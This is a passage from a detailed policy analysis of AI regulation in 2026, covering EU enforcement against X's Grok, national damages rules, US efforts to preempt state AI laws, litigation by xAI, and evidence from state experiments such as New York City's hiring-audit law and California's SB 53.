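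The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of old ones. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Her criticism of the reports seems fair, but the delay is harder to judge, because the Commission must let X answer its findings, and an earlier case against X took two years to produce a €120 million fine. After that fine, X proposed changes, which the EU accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende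 prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the Grok images in February 2026. The commission can get results faster through informal requests. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that in November the commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that an agent called Grok Bot had gathered, and that X suspended the practice.

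The AI Act's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December. Minnesota can seek a penalty for every image that gets past a filter, even a good one. The EU bans tools intended to make such images, and holds other developers responsible only if the images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce and the safeguards are inadequate. A company with a strong filter is therefore much safer under the EU's rule. Nine of the ten most popular websites that exist only to undress people were still available in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but regulators will have the same trouble finding the operators as San Francisco's city attorney did.

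### What still depends on the member state

Europeans mostly know which court they can use and which law it will apply, while Americans often have to litigate both questions. Differences between European countries appear later in a case, when a judge sets damages or an organisation tries to gather claimants.

| | Netherlands | Germany | France | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for grief after a death | €12,500 to €20,000 for each close relative | About €10,000 for each close relative | No cap, often €20,000 to €35,000 for a parent | At most €35,000, shared by the whole family |
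| Group claims for money | Residents are included unless they opt out | People must sign up | People must sign up | People must sign up |
| New product liability law, August 2026 | Bill in parliament | Bill in parliament | No published draft | No published draft |

Procedure may matter as much as damages. The customer in Utrecht can bring a claim of up to €25,000 in a Dutch local court without a lawyer. Her €10,000 case may therefore be worth pursuing even though the American customers' $30,000 cases aren't, but she might still need a medical expert. Offlimits could expect to recover little of its legal costs. After it defeated three companies, the court awarded it €2,226.57, mostly at fixed rates. A victims' fund supported it.

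For a family whose child has died, the amounts in the table are far smaller than a Californian jury might award, so European families have the same reason to sue in San Francisco as the Lebanese and Canadian families who have already done so. The company would ask the judge to leave the case to a court in the family's own country, on the ground that such a court is available and more convenient. EU rules would support that argument because they guarantee the company's customers the right to sue in their home country.

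## The campaign to replace state AI laws with a federal standard

Congress could replace state AI laws with a single federal standard, because the Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law. European countries similarly gave up some of their own rules to share the same product law. Since 2025, the Trump administration, several members of Congress and much of the AI industry have pushed for federal legislation to override state AI laws, but Congress has so far enacted none of their proposals.

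### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed. The federal medical privacy law, for example, lets states protect patients' records more strictly. A federal law can also set a ceiling, which stops states from adding to the federal rule, as Congress did for the safety of many medical devices. A moratorium stops states from regulating without putting a federal rule in place. For example, in 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

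The effect on the four chatbot customers depends on whether Congress passes a floor, a ceiling or a moratorium. A federal law could, for example, require companion chatbots to send questions about prescriptions to a pharmacist and let customers sue for $1,000 if a company ignored the rule. Congress could write that law as a floor or a ceiling, but a moratorium would contain no such rule.

| Customer | State AI and privacy claims now, besides tort | Federal floor | Federal ceiling on AI laws | Moratorium on AI laws |
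|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Company can't blame the AI's autonomy; possible $5,000 wiretap claim | Keeps both, gains $1,000 | Loses the bar on the autonomy defence, gains $1,000 | Loses the bar on the autonomy defence |
| Illinois | Therapy law as evidence of negligence; possible voiceprint claim | Keeps both, gains $1,000 | Loses the therapy law, gains $1,000 | Loses the therapy law |
| Texas | None that the customer can enforce | Gains $1,000 | Gains $1,000 | No change |
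| Fourth state | None | Gains $1,000 | Gains $1,000 | No change |

The table assumes that the ceiling and the moratorium would spare older laws not written for AI, such as California's wiretap act and Illinois's biometric act. A company would probably argue that allowing a claim over voiceprints also regulates AI, and it might win if the bill is loosely worded. The fourth customer does as well under a ceiling as under a floor, because that customer's state has no protections for a ceiling to remove. Under a moratorium, that customer would lose only the chance of the state's legislature acting later.

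For someone with a $30,000 hospital bill, though, the important question is whether state tort claims would still be allowed, and that can depend on a few words in the federal legislation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst while a doctor was treating a patient's heart. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict would impose one, so the patient's claims failed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. The federal boat safety act overrode any differing state "law or regulation", but the Court held that this phrase didn't cover tort claims, partly because the act also preserved liability under judge-made law.

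### The Senate vote and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium used the Federal Boat Safety Act's phrase "law or regulation" and exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so most negligence claims would probably have survived. The Senate's version shortened the ban to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, according to The Next Web. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

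The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. A compromise between two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, had just collapsed, and Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted with the majority to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives federal officials several ways to put pressure on states in the meantime:

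- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It began work on 10 January 2026.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make the states on the list ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or promise not to enforce them.
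- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress.

The draft bill could not override state laws on child safety. That limit doesn't apply to the Task Force or the funding conditions, although the White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to Fortune (2026). The Justice Department also has a newer AI task force with a different job. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating the department's own enforcement cases.

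An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The Constitution, treaties and federal laws take priority over state law, and Congress makes the federal laws. A president's order tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the authority, as the Supreme Court held in a 1986 case about telephone regulation. Congress must also state clearly any conditions it attaches to grants, so a state could argue that Congress never made broadband money depend on AI laws. A company therefore has to keep obeying a state's law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

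Federal pressure can still stop a state bill without legal force. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, with penalties of up to $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to The Next Web, officials offered no changes that would have satisfied them, and the bill died in the state Senate.

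### xAI v. Colorado

The administration first went to court against a state AI law by joining a lawsuit that xAI filed on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

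The free speech claim treats a model's answers as the developer's speech. On that view, a state that makes a developer reduce differences between groups is dictating what the developer says. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the act an effort to impose "a State-enforced orthodoxy". The argument is more plausible for a chatbot discussing politics than for a program that scores loan applications, because the law has long regulated lending decisions as conduct. But in *Garcia*, the Florida judge was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's conversation was speech.

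The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case later in April and focused on equal protection. It argued that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in results by race or sex, and that it exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

In *xAI v. Weiser*, the department reasoned that software will always produce some disparities, so a company facing liability would have to adjust its system by race and sex to remove them, according to Gibson's (2026) case summary.

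The second argument, against the exemption, is stronger because the exemption permits some deliberate discrimination, and courts examine such rules most closely. If a court accepted the first argument, the same reasoning would threaten the part of federal employment law that also penalises unintentional disparities.

No judge ruled on any of this. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case because legislators were about to change the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. Under his order, companies cannot be investigated or penalized for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Because both sides asked for the pause, it is little evidence of who would have won.

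Colorado repealed the 2024 act in May and replaced it with the narrower one on notices, explanations and human review. xAI had 28 days after the state adopted new legislation or rules to renew its request or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive. Mills described the suit as continuing in October, with enforcement suspended. But the order concerned the repealed act, and it is debatable whether it protects anyone from the new one.

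xAI's claims would be harder to make against the replacement. The duty to prevent disparities has gone, and with it most of the equal protection claim. The free speech claim would have to attack the notices and explanations, and courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own services. The vagueness claim may have kept more of its force, given how long the two sides have argued over the words "materially influence".

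### xAI and California's training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued days before it took effect, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described its own datasets too vaguely to show that the law would expose any trade secrets.

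This was a better test of state power than the Colorado case, because a judge weighed the arguments. But the ruling was only preliminary, and a company that identified a specific secret might do better. xAI's July suit against Minnesota's nudification ban relies only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

### The June 2026 House draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

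Trahan's office said the draft would displace AB 2013, which would have given xAI the result that Bernal had refused. The draft would also have "federalized" California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models. In their place, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

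The four customers would have lost very little. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft spared state laws of "general applicability", which should include negligence, and left companion chatbot laws alone. But the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. If a state required chatbots to refuse questions about stopping medicine, a company could comply by retraining its model, which looks like development, or by adding a filter, which looks like deployment. Companies would have had good reason to describe every state rule as regulating training.

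The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written and wanted Congress to fix it.

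According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

### The FTC and "ideological" state laws

The FTC carried out its part of the executive order on 1 July by voting 2 to 0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposed statement, a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards an ideological goal that the customers didn't ask for. If a state law forces a company to do that, the federal ban on deception may override the state law by implication. PPC Land (2026) reported that the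 proposal also targeted Colorado's revised act.

The reasoning has a gap because, if the deception consists of hiding the adjustment, a company can obey both laws by disclosing it. Colorado's replacement act is an especially odd target, since it mostly requires companies to tell people more.

Consumer and digital rights groups also objected that the FTC lacks the authority to override state laws (EPIC, 2026; EFF, 2026). EFF added that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) report that even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work. A final statement would only announce how the FTC interprets its statute, and a company would still have to persuade a judge to interpret it the same way.

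### The case for one standard

David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026 and remains on a presidential advisory committee, complains of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways". Obernolte and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz make similar arguments. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that supports this position and raised $125 million in 2025.

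The case for a federal standard is strongest for laws on model development. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so California's training rules also affect the product Texans use, and Texans can't vote out California's legislators. A federal regulator could also test models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, that few state offices have the staff or security clearance to assess. How much differing state laws cost companies is a separate dispute and harder to settle.

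The evidence that state laws actually conflict is weaker. New York's governor reworked the state's safety law for advanced models to follow California's closely, so a developer can comply with both using much the same documents. The argument about training doesn't justify overriding state rules on chatbots or hiring software, because companies can adjust those products by state.

### The case against replacing state law

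Opponents include Republicans as well as Democrats. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, says states must be able to act if companies sell sexualised chatbots to children. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, citing scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children and older people.

Most opponents don't object to federal law itself. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The same month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for "a strong floor" that states could exceed.

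The best evidence for opponents of preemption is that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a comprehensive law, while states enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 145 in 2025, by The Next Web's count. A federal ceiling would remove state protections as soon as it took effect, and the federal replacement might come late or prove weak. ERISA, for example, replaced state remedies with narrow federal ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in a plan that one leading AI developer published in June. The plan specified preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, and it addressed liability for severe harms in a single principle.

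Some federal preemption could help injured people, so opponents overstate their case when they treat all of it as a loss. Blackburn's 291-page draft bill of March 2026 would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks and most state laws on digital replicas of people. It would also have repealed Section 230 and let individuals sue AI developers under federal law. The customer in the fourth state, who gets nothing under the current patchwork of state laws, might well prefer that bill.

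### The November elections and the December bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Any bill still needs Trump's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

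The bills had changed by then. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and administration officials who had dismissed such dangers began to take them seriously. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were pending on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

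Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally signed on. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company with that approval might cite *Riegel* to argue that the approval also blocks tort claims, so the bill's wording on state law could affect whether injured people can sue.

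The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent moved someone's savings to the wrong account, that person might have a claim. The four chatbot customers probably would not, because they were using the product themselves, and they would still depend on the law of the state where each lives or sues.

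## Does variation between states produce learning or evasion?

None of the three AI bills pending in Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, so states will probably keep writing different rules for some time. Supporters of these differences expect states to try out rules and learn from each other's results. Critics expect companies to avoid the strict rules, and some states to write rules that mostly burden people elsewhere.

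### States as laboratories

The best-known defence of variation is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma ice business. The state required anyone opening such a business to show first that the area needed another supplier. New State Ice, an established company, sued a newcomer who had built a plant without a licence, and the Court struck down the law. In the passage quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

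Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) notes the irony that Brandeis's famous line about states as laboratories comes from a dissent. The experiment he defended, an Oklahoma law on the ice business, also protected an existing business from a competitor. Because ice melts in transit, that law had little effect outside Oklahoma, whereas a rule about how a Californian company trains its model affects users everywhere.

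In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout gave a different reason for variation. If towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services, families can move to the one they like best, and more people get what they want than under a single national policy. Tiebout assumed that people move freely, that they know what each town offers, and that no town's choices affect its neighbours. But hardly anyone moves to Illinois for its biometric law, and most people don't know which AI laws protect them. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because voters in Texas and California want different things from their governments.

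### Why states may experiment badly

Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that states will experiment too little. A state that tries something new pays for the drafting, the enforcement and the mistakes, while the other 49 can copy a success for free, so each state has a reason to wait. Politicians who want to be re-elected also have little reason to take risks.

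States may also compete to be lenient. A year after the ice case, Brandeis wrote in another dissent that states had loosened their company laws to attract businesses and their registration fees, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, describes the opposite effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A strict jurisdiction can set the standard for everyone if it has a large market, capable regulators and customers who won't move away, and if one version of the product is cheaper for companies than several. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) make much the same claim for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes most state AI laws, writing that the most restrictive state in effect binds every nationwide business. That is likely for rules on training a model but less likely for rules on what an app does, since xAI could restrict Grok's image tool only for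 Minnesotans.

A state's own interest can lead it to the wrong decision about an AI rule when its share of the cost differs from its share of the users. In an invented example, two states each have 5 percent of an AI product's users, and the developer has to follow any state's rule nationwide because it trains only one model. The state that hosts the developer bears 60 percent of the cost of any rule through lost jobs and taxes, while the other bears 1 percent.

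| Yearly effect | Whole country | State that hosts the developer | State that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rule: prevents $100 million of harm, costs $40 million | Gains $60 million | Gains $5 million, pays $24 million | Gains $5 million, pays $0.4 million |
| Wasteful rule: prevents $40 million of harm, costs $100 million | Loses $60 million | Gains $2 million, pays $60 million | Gains $2 million, pays $1 million |

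The host state rejects the useful rule, although it would make the country $60 million better off. The other state adopts both rules, including the one that costs the country $60 million. The power that lets it protect people the host state neglects also lets it impose wasteful rules on them.

The danger shrinks if the developer can apply a state's rule only in that state. The wasteful rule would then prevent $2 million of harm and cost $5 million, a net loss of $3 million. The company could also raise its prices in that state or leave it, and voters there would notice.

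California hosts most of the leading American developers, so by the logic of the example it should have weak rules. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required safety assessments, audits and a way to shut down the largest models. But a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and California now regulates AI more than most states do. About 12 percent of Americans live there, so the state gets more of the benefit than the host in the example. Developers would also find it hard to leave their engineers behind.

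### New York City's hiring audits

A state's rule is a useful experiment if it differs from other states' rules, someone measures its effects, and other states copy it or drop it because of the results. New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the most evidence of any American law on AI in hiring.

Since July 2023, employers in the city have had to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring software, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use it. The auditor compares results by sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using software that scores badly.

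For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because New York City's law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. If two companies use the same software, only one may need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and nobody outside can check. They have a reason to decide that they aren't, since a bad audit would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost far more than the city's fines.

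The published audits are also hard to find and often incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Most audits reported ratios above 0.8, but many left out applicants who hadn't stated their sex or race. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and five of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150, and the ratio to 0.6.

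In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" after an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same group. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had by then stopped using the software, although the city had not yet brought a case.

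Researchers have learned a lot from New York City's law about how to write an audit law, but not whether this one reduces discrimination. Employers could avoid it without leaving the city by giving a recruiter's opinion more weight than the software's score, or by saying they did. Colorado's new act largely closes that gap by covering any software that materially influences a decision, though its drafters may not have had New York in mind. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would also close the gap and let applicants sue both employers and software vendors.

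The city may yet run a better test, though better enforcement won't fix the definition. The city's enforcement department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more investigations of automated decisions.

### Copying before the results are in

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law. Her changes removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable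 risk of critical harm, but kept a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed the same legislative model and added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. ABC News reported in June 2026 that the bill passed almost unanimously. California may borrow from Illinois. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety measures, and Mills expects these to include outside evaluators and independent checks.

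New York and Illinois followed California's SB 53 in the clearest case of states copying each other on AI, but they did so before there was real evidence that it worked. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect. Similar requirements save developers work, but if California's approach misses something important, New York and Illinois may have copied the mistake. The first real evidence should come from the yearly summaries of incident reports that California must publish from 2027.

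Colorado's 2024 act, which borrowed its approach from the EU's AI Act, provided even less evidence about regulation. It never took effect, so nobody found out whether the impact assessments it required would have caught any discrimination. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, attribute most of the state's reversal to business pressure and the governor's working group, and the speed of the final weeks to federal pressure. They call the reversal the strongest sign yet that states won't follow the European model, though it is evidence about politics more than about whether the model works.

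The bill's sponsor in both years, Senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Colorado was lobbied for two years and then sued while other states watched, which fits Rose-Ackerman's theory. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, and the governor vetoed it.

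### Sandboxes and voluntary audits

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules if it reports what happens. Utah set one up in 2024 under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to lower fines or give a company time to fix violations. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was building a mental health app for schoolchildren. The office also studied mental health chatbots more generally before the state regulated them in 2025, and its work shaped that law.

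In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked alone. These checks allow a direct comparison between the software and a doctor, which New York City's law did not provide.

Texas's AI act, TRAIGA, includes a sandbox. A company can test a system for up to 36 months, and the state can't punish the company for breaking rules that the state has waived. In return, the company must report every three months on how well the system works and what its users say about it.

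Results from sandboxes may not apply to careless companies, because only companies that volunteer take part. Those companies also supply most of the information, and they have a reason to present it favorably because they want permission to continue. Sandboxes generally relax only the state's own penalties, so someone injured in a test could still sue for negligence.

California took another voluntary approach with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No company has to hire one. Companies can pay for their own assessments, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

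An early version of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence, but the final law leaves it out. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. A family suing over a chatbot could show the jury an audit warning that the company ignored, and the company could show that it passed the audit. SB 813 may improve the quality of audits, but the assessors' yearly reports to the state must cover only their methods and funding, and don't have to cover harm later caused by the systems they approved.

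### What the cost estimates measure

Most published estimates of what state laws cost come from groups that want Congress to limit those laws. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free enterprise, studied Colorado's 2024 act, and Crenshaw and Richards extended its work to the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, published *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*. California also commissioned an official estimate for its own rules. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains and criticises that estimate.

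| Estimate | Main figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | Colorado loses about 40,000 jobs by 2030 | Assumed that costs in six industries would rise by 1 percent |
| Crenshaw and Richards | The country loses up to 713,000 jobs by 2030 | Applied the Colorado assumption nationwide |
| CCIA | Preemption brings the federal government $600 billion by 2035 | Counted a forecast of AI's whole effect on growth as the effect of preemption |
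| ITIF | Fifty privacy laws cost out-of-state firms over $1 trillion in ten years | Modelled the costs of fifty separate laws |
| California, in Rinehart | Draft rules on automated decisions cost firms $835 million in the first year | Multiplied hours of work by wages and the number of firms |

The Colorado figures depend almost entirely on their assumptions. Common Sense Institute assumed that the act would raise costs by 1 percent, to show what even a small increase would do. Crenshaw and Richards then described a 1 percent fall in productivity as the institute's projection. The institute's other main figure, about 30,000 jobs lost in the wider technology sector, is based on a study that found venture capital deals in Europe had shrunk by about 40 percent after the GDPR. Applying that drop to venture capital in Colorado gives a loss of 764 jobs. The institute then applied the same 40 percent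 to the growth of the state's whole technology sector, which made the loss 40 times larger.

The Colorado Sun's opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) repeats that larger number and cites a report by the state Chamber of Commerce's foundation that the act helped drive technology companies away. Companies may well have changed their plans because they feared the act, but they never had to comply with it.

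CCIA's estimate has a plainer mistake. In one part, the trade group assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20 percent. In the other, it credits preemption with all $561 billion of the extra tax revenue that AI is forecast to produce, as though no one would use AI productively under state laws. A fifth of that revenue would be about $112 billion.

ITIF estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*. But ITIF had also estimated that one national law as strict as California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *ITIF warns in research report*. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the first excludes in-state costs, but they suggest that much of the expense comes from the strictness of the rules rather than from differences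 between states.

California's estimate is the easiest to check. Its economists assumed that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours to adapt a company's systems at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They averaged three guesses about how many businesses the rules would cover. Rinehart fairly objects that the average hides the highest figure, and that small firms would have to hire consultants at higher rates. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, but their answers, which ranged from 80 to 730, varied too widely to correct the official figure.

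A European study found that compliance makes up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system, and ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, applies that figure to state laws. But the study concerned the EU's demanding rules for high-risk systems, and no state now has an equivalent for private companies.

The cost of differences between state laws is how much more it costs to obey fifty state laws than one national law that is equally strict overall. None of these estimates measures that. They also leave out most of the laws' benefits, such as injuries prevented or fair loan decisions, so they can't show whether any rule is worth its cost.

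### How far the laws really differ

The laws may be less varied than the bill counts suggest. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific duties on developers or deployers. Hayden concludes that states are moving towards a consensus. The states do share concerns, but companies have to comply with the details of each law, and these differ. For example, Hayden describes specific protections for children in the chatbot laws of California, Texas and New Hampshire, of which only Texas's include age checks.

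Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, stresses differences between state laws in definitions, duties and enforcement. Small differences can be expensive if a lawyer has to interpret each one, though they rarely make it impossible to obey two laws at once.

Privacy law has converged further. By January 2026, 20 states had general privacy acts, most of them on Virginia's model (Crenshaw, 2026). A report for ITIF found that these acts agree on more important points than they differ on (Johnson, 2026). Four years earlier, ITIF had warned that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost $1 trillion. But as Virginia's model spread, more Americans gained rights over their data without the power to sue over violations.

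### Reducing differences without Congress

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts model acts so that states can adopt the same text. Its commercial code governs sales of goods in nearly every state, but its model privacy act has been much less successful. Nebraska was the first state to consider the privacy act, in 2022, according to IAPP's *Projected $1T compliance costs for state privacy law patchwork*. Legislators elsewhere preferred to copy Virginia's law, and companies prefer a law they already follow to a new one, even if the new one is well drafted.

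Coordinating bills between states is risky because any of them may fail. In 2024 BSA, a software industry group, urged Colorado to keep its AI bill in line with one in Connecticut. Connecticut's bill failed that spring, leaving Colorado's act on its own.

States can also sign an interstate compact, a contract between them that can set up a joint agency. Most states belong to one for life insurance, so an insurer can get a policy approved once for all of them. States in an AI compact could share the cost of testing advanced models, which few could afford alone. But a compact may not be able to override its members' laws. In *Amica Life Insurance v. Wertz* (2020), an insurer relied on the compact's rule that an insurer need not pay if the customer dies by suicide within two years of the policy's start. Colorado's statute allowed that exclusion only in the first year, and the customer had died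 in the second. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the legislature couldn't let an interstate body override the statute, at least without Congress's approval.

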